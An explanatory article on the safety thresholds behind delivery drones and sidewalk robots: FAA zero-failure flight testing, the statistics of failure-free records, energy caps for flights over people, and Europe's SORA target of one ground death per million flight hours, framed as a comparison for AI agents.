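# Why delivery drones and sidewalk robots were slow to arrive, and what their safety thresholds suggest for AI agents

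## What a safety threshold is, and how a failure rate is shown

Delivery drones are small unmanned aircraft that carry parcels, meals or medical supplies to customers. Sidewalk robots are small wheeled machines that make similar deliveries along pavements, crossing roads where pedestrians do. Companies promised both in the early and mid-2010s, and both took about a decade to reach ordinary customers in large numbers. In that time, regulators had to decide how often such a machine may fail, and operators had to find a way to show that theirs failed less often. Companies that release AI agents (AI models that use software tools to take actions over many steps, with limited human direction) now face a similar problem.

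### From the first promises to late 2026

In 2012, the US Congress first charged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with bringing drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A year later, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled its delivery drones on *60 Minutes* and predicted that deliveries could begin within four to five years. *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026) compares that forecast with what followed. Sidewalk robots started a little later. *Delivery Robots Are Coming to These Four Cities in July* (Addady, 2016) reported that Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, was about to send out its six-wheeled robots in London, Bern and Düsseldorf, and described its plans with two food delivery services, a courier firm and a grocery group.

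Years of trials came next. The FAA ran a pilot programme for drone operations from 2017 through 2020, and Bezos's five years ran out in the middle of it. Zipline, now one of the largest drone operators, completed its millionth delivery only in April 2024. It reached two million less than two years later, in January 2026, as Food On Demand's *Zipline Flies Past 2 Million Deliveries, Expands to Houston and Phoenix* records, and had passed 2.5 million by July. The retailer Walmart (2026), which hires Zipline and Alphabet's drone company Wing, announced its own millionth drone delivery in May 2026 and said that 40% of the total had come in a single quarter. By August it was close to two million. (The Walmart and Zipline totals overlap, so adding them would count some flights twice.)

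Sidewalk robots have made more deliveries than that. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports 10 million by April 2026, from a fleet of more than 3,000 robots in eight countries. Starship Technologies (2026) claimed in June that its robots make roughly one in five grocery deliveries in Finland.

Both kinds of machine remain a small part of the delivery trade. Amazon delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Sataua, but it delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States by all methods. Companies plan much larger drone operations. Walmart and Zipline run 21 sites together and agreed in November to add 300, and Uber is aiming for a million drone deliveries a day with Zipline by 2029 (Dina, 2026, *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*).

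Sataua attributes Amazon's decade of delay to regulatory hurdles, technical setbacks and noise complaints from residents. "Regulatory hurdles" can mean that no legal route exists, however good the machine is, or that a route exists but the operator cannot show that it meets the required reliability standard. A safety threshold causes the delay only in the second case. Uncertainty over who pays for an accident can also stop a launch, as can opposition from a city council or neighbourhood. Even a legal, reliable and welcome robot has to compete on cost with a person on a bicycle. In April 2026, after more than a decade in business, Starship said its deliveries cost three to four dollars less than a human rider's.

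These causes are easy to confuse from outside, since an operator can wait for a rule and lose money in the same year. Also, some numbers in a regulator's file don't concern safety. In November 2026 the FAA published a draft assessment of the noise, wildlife and other environmental effects of Zipline's plan for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). The FAA found that noise would stay below its thresholds of significance if the charging and pickup points kept a set distance from noise-sensitive places. Those thresholds are numerical limits, but they are unrelated to how often a drone falls.

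### Frequency, severity and exposure

Risk combines how often something goes wrong with how bad it is when it does. A machine that stalls on a pavement once a day and a machine that drops onto a playground once in ten years may do the same harm on average, but few people would see them as equal.

Weight and speed give a first idea of severity. The Zipline aircraft in the Arizona plan weighs about 63 pounds fully loaded and cruises at about 70 miles per hour, which gives it roughly 14,000 joules of kinetic energy. A robot of the same weight moving at 4 miles per hour has about 46 joules, some 300 times less. But a machine can cause more harm than its own energy could inflict directly. In October 2026 a Starship robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and struck it. Standing passengers fell, and the robot's own energy of about 46 joules contributed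 almost nothing to their injuries. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident log, reports that the city's transport company put the number of injured at up to nine.

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of use. The amount of use is called exposure, and it can be measured in hours flown, miles driven or deliveries made. The choice of unit changes how a record looks. Starship's 10 million deliveries covered 22 million kilometres and about 200 million road crossings. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that the fleet had caused ten serious injuries. That would be one per million deliveries, one per 2.2 million kilometres, or one per 20 million crossings. All three figures are correct, but a company would probably advertise the last. The sensible unit is the one that the danger grows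 with. If most of the danger lies in crossing roads, exposure should be counted in crossings, so that long stretches of quiet pavement don't lower the failure rate.

The kind of failure being counted matters as much as the unit. In January 2026, Zipline (2026) reported 125 million miles flown "without a serious injury". In a second announcement in July, Zipline (2026) reported 135 million miles "without a safety incident", which is a broader claim, but did not define an incident. It is unclear whether the term would cover a package landing in a swimming pool, as one of Amazon's did in Richmond, Texas, in August 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the customer said she probably wouldn't want drone deliveries any more.

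The number of failures also depends on how much the fleet flies, so a failure rate that is tolerable in a trial with a dozen aircraft can be intolerable when the same type of aircraft flies at scale. Walsh notes that each Arizona delivery could involve three flight segments, so 130,000 deliveries a day would mean up to 390,000 transits. If a transit lasts about three minutes, Zipline's median flight time in January, the fleet would fly about 19,500 hours a day. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that is about 20 failures a day over two metropolitan areas. At one per 100,000 hours, it is about one every five days, and at one per million, about one every seven weeks.

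### Four kinds of limit

A safety threshold can sit at different points on the path from a fault to an injury. For a drone the path looks like this:

deaths per hour = failures per hour × chance that a failure hits someone × chance that the hit kills

A hypothetical drone that fails once every 1,000 hours, hits a person in one of every 100 failures and kills one of every ten people it hits would cause one death per million hours.

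A regulator can set its limit on the harm, the left-hand side. The highest rate of a stated harm that it accepts is called a target level of safety, such as Europe's figure of one death on the ground per million flight hours. This kind of limit comes closest to what the public cares about, and it lets the operator choose how to meet it. Flying over farmland, for example, lowers the chance of hitting someone without any change to the aircraft. But deaths are so rare that hardly anyone can measure the rate directly.

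The limit can also apply to failures, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The FAA has done this with flight tests that allow no failures. Failures happen more often than deaths, so a test can count them, and the count can include every loss of control. This measure is somewhat crude, because a drone that comes down in an empty field counts the same as one that comes down in a street.

A cap on impact energy, usually set by limiting weight and speed, can be checked without statistics. An inspector can do this with a scale and a stopwatch before the machine makes its first delivery, which helps explain why such caps appealed to the US states that wrote laws for sidewalk robots. The Tallinn bus is an example of a risk that such a cap doesn't cover.

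The remaining option is to compare the machine with people doing the same job. Their failure rate, called the human baseline, has become the usual standard for robotaxis, and Zipline uses it too. In its January announcement, Zipline compared its 125 million miles with about 120 million miles of American driving, which by its figures involved nearly 600 crashes, about 100 injuries and at least one death. The comparison is useful but imprecise, because the car figures include crashes and injuries in general, while the claim for the drones covers only serious injuries. The drones also have no one on board to injure. A fair baseline has to count the same failures for both, per unit of the same job.

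### What a clean record can show

All of these limits except the energy cap raise the same practical question. If a machine has run for some time without a failure, how low does that show its failure rate to be?

Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of r per hour. In a very short interval of t hours, the chance of a failure is about rt, so the chance of none is about 1 − rt. A test of n hours contains n/t such intervals. If failures are independent, the chance of getting through the whole test without one is about (1 − rt) raised to the power n/t. As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

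A poor machine can therefore get through a test without a failure by luck, and the tester has to decide how much luck to allow for. Testers usually rule out any failure rate r that would give a clean run a chance of 5% or less. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So n hours without a failure show only that r is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The machine may be close to perfect, or it may fail twice every n hours on average, since a machine that bad would still get through cleanly about one time in seven.

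The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not the chance that this particular drone is below the limit. Estimating that chance would also require a view, formed before the test, of how reliable drones of this kind tend to be.

The table gives the length of a zero-failure test, a fixed-length trial that the machine passes only if no failure of the named kinds occurs. The last column is calculated for 50 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day.

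| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 50 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | about 20 months |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | about 16 years |

The top row is a modest test programme. The bottom row would take longer than the time since Bezos announced delivery drones. Researchers who did the same calculation in miles for self-driving cars found the same problem.

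Passing is also harder than the table suggests. A machine whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass only one time in twenty. To have an even chance of passing, its rate must be less than a quarter of the limit, and to have a nine-in-ten chance, about 1/28 of the limit. A single failure does not prove that the machine exceeds the limit, but a test planned to allow one must run for about 4.7/r hours instead of 3/r, or 4,700 hours for the top row.

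If Zipline's July claim of 135 million miles without an incident is accurate, the formula puts its incident rate below one per 45 million miles. The company's figures for cars imply about one injury per 1.2 million miles, so the drones look far safer on injuries, even though the comparison is loose. Zipline's record is too short to show whether the drones also cause fewer deaths. The car figures imply roughly one death per 120 million miles, and ruling out a rate that high would take 360 million miles without a death.

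Every new machine faces a circular problem. A fleet can quickly gather evidence of a very low failure rate once it is flying at scale, but the regulator has to decide before then, when the fleet cannot yet gather that evidence. At full capacity and three minutes a transit, for example, the Arizona fleet would fly 3 million hours in about five months.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which fits delivery machines poorly. Starship blamed the Tallinn error on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Any of its robots crossing there after dark would have faced the same conditions, and the company rerouted its fleet away from the junction. When one cause can produce many failures, a million crossings elsewhere are much weaker evidence of safety than a million independent trials would be.

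It also assumes that the design does not change. Starship says that it continuously uses the data from its 22 million kilometres to improve the robots' perception and navigation. That presumably makes the robots safer, but it means that a different version of the robot drove the early kilometres. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software that steers the robot changes, unless someone can show that the change could not have made the robot less safe.

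The test also has to resemble real use. Zipline's miles come from more than one aircraft, including a long-range drone that drops its packages by parachute. The plan for Phoenix and Tucson uses a different model, which can hover, and would fly it over both metropolitan areas around the clock, with about 5% of flights between 10 at night and 7 in the morning. Engineers have to judge how many of the 135 million miles are relevant to a hovering aircraft over a suburb at night, and 3/n doesn't account for that judgement.

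## The FAA's flight test with no failures allowed

The FAA centred its approval process for small delivery drones on a zero-failure test, which it called durability and reliability testing. A company that builds a new aircraft normally needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. The FAA has long rulebooks for airliners and helicopters, but it had none for a 50-pound drone with nobody on board, so it used a provision for "special classes" of aircraft that lets it write criteria for one design at a time. In November 2020 it proposed criteria for ten drones, and the list in the FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* later grew to twelve.

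One example is the Wingcopter 198, whose criteria the FAA published in the Federal Register in March 2022. The drone weighs up to 53 pounds, takes off vertically and cruises on a wing at up to 70 knots, about 80 miles per hour. Wingcopter wanted to deliver packages over people and beyond the pilot's sight, with up to 20 aircraft per pilot.

### From the concept of operations to a pass or a fail

The applicant first submits a concept of operations, which describes where, how and under what limits the drone will fly. The FAA uses it to set the length and conditions of the test. A drone that will work over farmland needs fewer test hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. The conditions the applicant demonstrates then become limits in the flight manual.

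At first the FAA planned to base the test on the maximum population density below the drone. It dropped the plan because population density is a poor guide to how many people are underneath. A route through a city may follow a greenway with few people on it, while an industrial district with almost no residents may be crowded during working hours.

The test flights must cover every phase of flight and the worst permitted combinations of weight, balance, wind, temperature and battery condition. The pilots can't be exceptionally skilled, and the maker can't do more maintenance or use better ground equipment than it will require of customers. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), an industry standard based on the FAA's requirements, calls for at least three aircraft and, for many of the extreme conditions, at least three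 flights. Three flights without a failure show only that the chance of failure on such a flight is below about 63%, at 95% confidence, so nearly all the statistical evidence has to come from the much larger number of ordinary flights.

Four outcomes fail the test:

- **Loss of flight:** the drone does not complete its flight as planned, for example because it hits something.
- **Loss of control:** the drone departs from controlled flight, as in a spin.
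- **Loss of containment:** the drone strays appreciably from its flight path or operating area.
- **Emergency landing outside the recovery area:** the drone comes down somewhere the operator had not designated for landing.

A drone that detects a weak motor and lands safely in an empty park therefore fails the test. The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, objected that a controlled landing in a safe place should not count against the applicant. The FAA disagreed, and later explained in its criteria for Wing's Hummingbird drone (Federal Register, January 2024) that this part of the test measures reliability, not the consequences of failure.

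The consequences come in a second set of tests, in which the applicant breaks things on purpose. The ASTM standard gives minimum versions of them:

| What fails | How the tester causes it |
|---|---|
| Motor | Switch off at least one remotely in a critical phase of flight |
| Radio link to the pilot | Cut it during take-off, landing and the change to and from forward flight |
| Satellite navigation | Cut it in the same phases and near the edge of the permitted area |
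| Control surface | Lock it at full deflection |
| Control station | Shut off its power during an automated flight |
| Several aircraft at once | Cause failures in at least three, one of which needs the pilot to act |

Only loss of control or containment counts as a failure in these tests, so a drone that loses a motor and descends under a parachute can pass. ASTM asks for most of these tests only once in each relevant phase. One success shows that the drone's response to a dead motor can work, but gives almost no evidence of how often it would.

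The FAA also requires both sets of tests to include the highest supervision ratio, the number of aircraft that one pilot oversees at a time. The pilots' union ALPA (Air Line Pilots Association) doubted that 20 to one was safe. It wanted the need to intervene in several aircraft at once to be "extremely remote". If each aircraft needed its pilot for three minutes every 50 hours, and those moments were independent, the chance that one of the other 19 needed help during the same three minutes would be about 2%. But a jammed satellite signal, which ALPA mentioned, could affect all 20 together. The FAA replied that it would base the minimum reliability on the applicant's concept of operations, and that a drone fails if the ratio causes a loss of control or containment during testing.

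### How many hours, and what they show

The published criteria don't include the required number of flight hours. The FAA put the details in a separate document on means of compliance, which it gave only to applicants. When a commenter asked whether the test was meant to show that a drone met a numerical safety objective, the FAA answered only that the applicant had to accumulate flight hours successfully. In the Wing criteria, it wrote that the means of compliance would depend on the reliability level the applicant proposed to meet.

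We can still work out what a given number of test hours would prove, because n hours without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n per hour. Suppose the limit were one death per million flight hours. If one crash in 100 killed someone in a busy district, the drone could crash at most once every 10,000 hours, and the test would have to last 30,000 hours. If one crash in 10,000 killed someone over farmland, the drone could crash once every 100 hours, and 300 test hours would be enough. The FAA asks for fewer hours in the countryside by the same logic, though its actual figures may be quite different.

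The Matternet M2, a four-rotor drone that carries up to 4.4 pounds, made "thousands of flights" in testing, according to *How Matternet’s drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, by the company's lawyers at Hogan Lovells. If 3,000 of those flights were consecutive and had no failures, the failure rate is below about one per 1,000 flights. At ten minutes each, they total 500 hours, which puts the rate below about one per 170 hours. The flight count and duration are guesses, but a few thousand short flights can't show a failure rate anywhere near as low as one per 100,000 hours.

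One commenter on the Wingcopter criteria asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable. The FAA replied that "there is no acceptable percentage of failures in testing." This rule is less strict than it sounds, because a short test that allows no failures can be easier to pass than a long one that allows two.

The Small UAV Coalition asked the FAA not to restart the count after a single failure if the applicant found the cause and proved that it had fixed it. We learn little about the motors or the software from a bad connector that fails after 2,900 hours, and restarting the count would waste the evidence already gathered about both. But the applicant may have misidentified the cause, or the fix may introduce a new fault.

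Restarting after each failure adds little flying time for a reliable drone but a lot for an unreliable one. If a drone has a constant failure rate r and needs n consecutive clean hours, its average total flying time, including restarts, is (e^(rn) − 1)/r. If n is 3,000 hours, a drone that fails once every 10,000 hours needs about 3,500 hours on average. One that fails every 3,000 hours needs about 5,200, and one that fails every 1,000 hours needs about 19,000. An unreliable drone can still pass eventually if its maker can afford to keep trying. The FAA partly guards against this by requiring the test report to include every flight an aircraft makes once its testing has begun.

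In 2022 the FAA did not accept the coalition's request, saying it did not intend analysis to be part of the process. By 2024 it had softened its position. After a failure, it might require more flight hours, "up to and including" a reset to zero, depending on how much redesign was needed to prevent a recurrence. That seems a reasonable compromise.

### Testing the whole drone or analysing its parts

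Airliners have to meet a very different standard. FAA rule § 25.1309 requires that a catastrophic system failure be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour, and that no single failure be enough to cause one.

The number came from accident records and a rough assumption. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

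Nobody can show a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flying, because it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 16,000 years for 50 aircraft each flying ten hours a day. Engineers instead list the ways parts can fail, estimate a rate for each and combine them. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if one computer failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the other computer, such as a shared software bug, the chance rises to about one in 100 million, ten times the limit. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes.

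ALPA asked the FAA to hold Wingcopter's equipment and systems to § 25.1309 as a minimum. The FAA refused, writing that the analysis that rule requires would be inappropriate for a drone this small and simple, and that testing would ensure its reliability. It gave a similar answer to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which wanted a structured development process for critical software. The FAA wanted to test the drone as a whole rather than inspect how the company wrote the code.

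Each method catches problems that the other misses. A flight test can expose a fault nobody thought to list, and it doesn't depend on guessed failure rates for cheap commercial parts. It is much worse at finding rare faults. Software that mishandles an unusual combination of wind and signal loss can run for 3,000 hours without failing if that combination never comes up. An airliner failure can kill hundreds of passengers, while a drone carries none, so there is a good case for accepting a much higher failure rate in drones. That doesn't settle how high the rate should be, though, and the FAA's public criteria don't state one.

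After EASA pointed out that an applicant can't choose which failures to induce without understanding how the systems interact, the FAA agreed that this might require some analysis. But when ALPA asked in the Wing case for a maximum failure rate for essential parts, the FAA declined to set one. It would rely instead on maintenance instructions and on life limits based on how many hours the most-flown test aircraft had flown without a failure.

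EASA also pointed out that a test with many flight hours limits changes to the design, which matters more for a fast-moving industry. The ASTM standard requires the hardware and software to stay the same throughout the test. Wing, Zipline and Amazon were all still developing their aircraft. Amazon's proposed criteria in 2020 were for the MK27, but its final criteria in January 2022 were for the MK27-2. Zipline applied with its Sparrow but plans to fly a different model over Phoenix. The FAA told EASA that it was developing procedures for changes to drones certified in this way.

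### Four years for Matternet

Matternet applied for a type certificate for its M2 drone on 21 May 2018, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020). The FAA took 30 months to propose criteria and another 15 to issue the final version, in February 2022, which together made up most of Matternet's wait for the certificate. Aviation Week's *FAA Awards Type Certification For Matternet M2 Drone* dates the announcement of the certificate to 7 September 2022. O'Connor's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* reports that the M2 was the first non-military drone to earn one.

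The FAA handled noise separately. It had no noise standard that fit the M2, so it proposed a rule that applied only to that aircraft.

Other applicants had a harder time. For *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), also known as the A27 study, researchers from ASSURE, a university group working for the FAA, sat in on the agency's meetings with several drone makers over 23 months. The first estimate for the whole process had been about 90 days. After two and a half years, the researchers knew of only a few companies that had reached flight testing, about the midpoint of the process. One company withdrew after 20 months, and another had not started its demonstration flights after 25 months.

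The causes of the delay were mostly administrative. The FAA sometimes took more than three months to review a manual, reassigned project managers, and changed document templates and requirements after applicants had submitted their work. It also began basing test hours on a "reliability category" instead of population density, which made it difficult to plan a budget. Applicants contributed to the delay too. Many had no aviation background, and those with one generally did better. One firm with military manufacturing experience found the process too burdensome for products that the FAA classed as low-risk.

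ASSURE didn't follow any applicant to a certificate, and it kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether the slow ones also had weak aircraft. Even so, in the cases ASSURE describes, the years of preparation before the zero-failure test held companies back more than the test itself, since a company that had not begun its demonstration flights could not have failed them. ASSURE recommended that the FAA publish its means of compliance, give realistic timelines and set time limits for its own reviews.

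The second certificate went to the Airobotics Optimus-1EX, an emergency-response and data-collection drone, in September 2023, after another four years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA grants type certificate for Airobotics emergency response and data collection drone*. ParaZero, which supplied the drone's parachute, claimed in *Airobotics Optimus 1-EX Drone Receives Historic U.S. FAA Type Certification* that the parachute had "streamlined" the flight hours Airobotics had to demonstrate. A vendor's press release is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, the FAA required fewer hours because the parachute reduced the harm from a crash, although its published criteria describe no such reduction.

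In July 2026 DroneLife still described Matternet as the only holder of a type certificate for a delivery drone. Of the ten other designs with FAA criteria, six came from the delivery companies Amazon, Zipline, Wing, Wingcopter, Flytrex and Flirtey. Wing applied in September 2018, four months after Matternet, and the FAA issued the final criteria for Wing's design more than five years later.

### Why most operators flew under exemptions

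Amazon, Wing and Zipline expanded anyway, because they could fly without a type certificate. The FAA's standard rule for small drones, Part 107, keeps them within the pilot's sight. An operator that wants to fly beyond that range needs a certified aircraft, a waiver or an exemption, according to an FAA policy notice. A waiver or exemption lets one operator depart from a rule under stated conditions. Airlines and other companies that carry goods for hire normally have to use certified aircraft, but the FAA exempted several drone operators from that requirement while it evaluated their designs. Matternet also used this route and began paid deliveries with UPS in 2019, three years before it received its certificate.

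Exemptions had drawbacks. Hogan Lovells' *FAA reaches critical milestone on the road to UAS type certification* called the case-by-case approvals cumbersome and time-consuming. Andreas Raptopoulos, Matternet's chief executive, told Aerospace America that the FAA generally limited how close a drone could come to people and buildings, and whether it could fly over bystanders. Airobotics said in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Airobotics Drone Receives FAA Type Certification* (2023) that uncertified drones face great obstacles in getting waivers to fly over people.

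But the certificate solved less than its supporters hoped, because it approves a design and the FAA grants permission to operate separately. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-00033* shows that Matternet still held a waiver for some flights in 2025, after its certification. A company could therefore spend four years on a certificate, freeze its design for the test and still need permission for particular operations. With an exemption, it could start earning money earlier but had to accept tighter limits on where it flew. Most delivery companies chose the exemption, which was probably sensible. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes the FAA's later proposal to replace this system.

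### Energy caps for flights over people

The FAA also sets impact limits for small drones that fly over people. Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drones, summarises the four categories:

| Category | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs under 250 grams |
| 2 | Injury less severe than from 11 foot-pounds of energy |
| 3 | Injury less severe than from 25 foot-pounds, plus limits on where it flies |
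| 4 | The FAA has certified the aircraft |

The legal test for Category 2 and 3 drones limits the injury they can cause, though people often describe its 11 and 25 foot-pound thresholds as caps on the drone's own energy. Any injury a Category 2 drone causes must be less severe than the one a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds of kinetic energy to a person. A one-pound weight has that much energy after falling 11 feet. Category 3 uses the same test with 25 foot-pounds. Drones in the first three categories also can't have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

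The distinction matters because a drone rarely transfers all its energy to the person it hits. A light plastic frame may bend or break, or the drone may strike at an angle. Virginia Tech's *Means of compliance* describes a method, developed with the university's injury biomechanics centre, for measuring how badly a drone would hurt someone. According to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.155 Means of Compliance*, the maker can show compliance by test, analysis or inspection, and then submits a declaration to the FAA.

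This is much quicker than flying thousands of failure-free hours, but it rules out most delivery drones. At its maximum cruise speed, the 53-pound Wingcopter has about 11,500 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. A rigid object of the same weight would reach 25 foot-pounds after falling less than six inches. A parachute or a softer frame helps, but it would have to remove nearly all of the aircraft's energy.

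Category 4 is for aircraft that can't meet such a cap. Rupprecht Law explains that the first three categories reduce the energy of an impact, while certification reduces its likelihood. The FAA could therefore accept drones with up to 25,000 foot-pounds of energy, a thousand times the Category 3 limit, as "low-risk" in durability and reliability testing.

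## Europe's limit of one death per million flight hours

Under Europe's Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a drone operator starts with a limit of one death per million flight hours and works backwards to how often its drone may go out of control. The FAA's criteria set no such limit. EASA adopted the current version of SORA, 2.5, in 2025.

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national regulators, wrote the method. JARUS (2024) lists staff of EASA and the FAA as contributors to version 2.5, as well as staff of Wing, Zipline, Amazon, Matternet and the drone maker DJI. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) based its own version on the same text, according to its *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

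EU law has three categories of drone flight, and SORA applies to the middle one, called "specific". Most delivery flights go beyond the pilot's sight and belong to this category, where the operator needs permission from its national authority. Small drones that stay within the pilot's sight mostly fall in the "open" category and need no authorisation. Drones that carry passengers fall in the "certified" category, with approvals much like those for ordinary aircraft.

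### What the targets count

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives one target for the ground and two for the air:

- **On the ground:** fewer than one death per million flight hours.
- **Where pilots mostly keep apart by looking out, mainly in uncontrolled airspace:** fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours.
- **Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, mainly in controlled airspace:** fewer than one mid-air collision per billion flight hours.

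The stated reason is that drones should endanger third parties (people who have no part in the flight) no more than crewed aviation does, a risk that EASA regards as socially acceptable. The ground target counts deaths, which are easy to define and rarely go unreported, while the two air targets count collisions. Non-fatal injuries on the ground don't count towards any target, and SORA doesn't cover privacy, insurance or environmental damage.

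Matching crewed aviation's safety can mean matching the accident rate of comparable crewed aircraft or matching the rate of deaths on the ground. An earlier JARUS document used the accident rate, and allowed one accident per 10,000 hours for drones too light to have a crewed equivalent. SORA starts from deaths on the ground, and for the most dangerous flights it allows one loss of control per million hours, a hundred times fewer.

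Drones flying over crowds must crash less often than crewed aircraft to keep the people below equally safe. A crewed crash mostly kills people on board, and JARUS had found that deaths on the ground were about a hundred times rarer than fatal accidents. A drone has nobody on board, but over a packed square almost every crash could kill a bystander. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document* on its draft guidance for the most dangerous flights, several commenters called the resulting limits arbitrary or too strict compared with crewed aviation, but EASA has the stronger argument.

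### The ten steps

1. The operator describes the planned flights, including the aircraft, area, height and procedures.
2. It scores the danger to people on the ground from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size and speed and the densest population beneath it.
3. It can lower this ground score with safeguards, such as a parachute. A score that stays above 7 takes the flight out of SORA.
4. It grades the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft from a (very unlikely) to d.
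5. It can lower the air grade, for example by flying only at certain times or places.
6. It shows how the drone will avoid any crewed aircraft it does meet.
7. It combines the ground score and the air grade into one of six assurance levels, from I to VI.
8. It works out how reliably it must stop the drone from escaping into the surrounding area.
9. It looks up how strictly it must meet each of 17 safety objectives, on matters such as design, maintenance and crew training.
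10. It collects the evidence in a file for the national authority.

### From deaths to losses of control

The assurance level in step 7 matters most because each level corresponds to a maximum permitted rate of loss of control. EASA counts a situation as a loss of control when its outcome "highly relies on providence" or when no contingency procedure can handle it. This includes a drone leaving its planned area or making an unplanned emergency shutdown inside that area.

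The definition differs from the FAA's list of failures, so failure rates from the two systems can't be compared directly. A drone with a weak motor that lands safely in an empty park fails the FAA's test but probably counts as in control under SORA, provided the operator's contingency procedure covered such a landing.

To get from deaths to losses of control, we divide the target by the number of people whom each loss of control is expected to kill:

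permitted losses of control per hour = target deaths per hour ÷ expected deaths per loss of control

The table gives the permitted rate for each level.

| Assurance level | One loss of control permitted every | Losses of control per expected death | Who vouches for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 hours | 100,000 | Designer's statement can suffice |
| II | 100 hours | 10,000 | Designer's statement can suffice |
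| III | 1,000 hours | 1,000 | Designer's statement can suffice |
| IV | 10,000 hours | 100 | EASA verifies the design |
| V | 100,000 hours | 10 | EASA issues a type certificate |
| VI | 1 million hours | 1 | EASA issues a type certificate |

The rates for levels V and VI come from the EASA response document, which takes them from Annex F, SORA's theoretical annex. A commenter in the EASA document gives the figure of 1,000 losses of control per death at level III. The rates for the lower levels also match the length of the flight tests that regulators accept as proof. Level I allows one loss of control every ten hours, but it applies to flights over fenced-off or nearly empty land.

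Most operators never have to prove the rate itself. They meet the 17 objectives as strictly as their level requires, and regulators assume that a drone built, maintained and flown that way will stay within the limit. EASA describes the list as drawn from the experience of many experts. Expert judgement is a reasonable basis, but nobody has shown from accident records that a level IV operation loses control a tenth as often as a level III one.

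The air grade can override a low ground score. A drone over empty fields needs only level I or II if its air grade is a, but it needs at least level IV if the grade is c, and level VI if it is d.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery drone flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. Suppose also that each loss of control ends in a crash that kills everyone within an area of 10 square metres. Each loss of control then kills 0.01 people on average, so a limit of one death per million flight hours allows one loss of control per 10,000 hours.

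A parachute that prevents nine in ten of those deaths would cut the expected deaths per loss of control to 0.001, so the drone could lose control once every 1,000 hours and still meet the target. Moving the route to an area with 100 people per square kilometre would have the same effect. With both changes, the drone could lose control once every 100 hours.

| Flight | Expected deaths per loss of control | Our arithmetic permits one every | SORA's level | SORA permits one every |
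|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, no parachute | 0.01 | 10,000 hours | V | 100,000 hours |
| Suburb, with parachute | 0.001 | 1,000 hours | IV | 10,000 hours |
| Emptier route, no parachute | 0.001 | 1,000 hours | IV | 10,000 hours |
| Emptier route, with parachute | 0.0001 | 100 hours | III | 1,000 hours |

The last two columns assume an air grade of a or b. SORA is ten times stricter than our arithmetic in every row because it sorts drones and populations into broad bands. EASA uses an impact area of 6.5 square metres for drones up to one metre across and 65 square metres for those up to three metres. A drone with a 10-square-metre impact area goes into the 65-square-metre class, and a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre goes into the band for densities up to 5,000.

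At the top of a density band, though, the rounding allows more risk than the target. A three-metre drone over 5,000 people per square kilometre would have an average of 0.325 people in its impact area. At the level V limit of one loss of control per 100,000 hours, it would cause more than three deaths per million hours if everyone in the area dies. The limit matches the target at about 1,500 people per square kilometre. EASA partly compensates by having operators assess the whole route at the density of its densest part, since most of a typical flight passes over fewer people. That rule would add little safety margin for a drone that flew all day over an evenly dense suburb.

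The credit for a parachute depends on how well it works and how strong the operator's evidence is. A device that reduces the effects of an impact lowers the ground score by one point at medium robustness and by two at high robustness. For two points, EASA must verify the device. The operator also has to recalculate the buffer around its route, because a drone under a parachute can drift. Our factor of ten also assumes that the parachute opens independently of whatever caused the crash. If a dead battery can both stop the motors and keep the parachute from opening, the parachute reduces the risk by much less.

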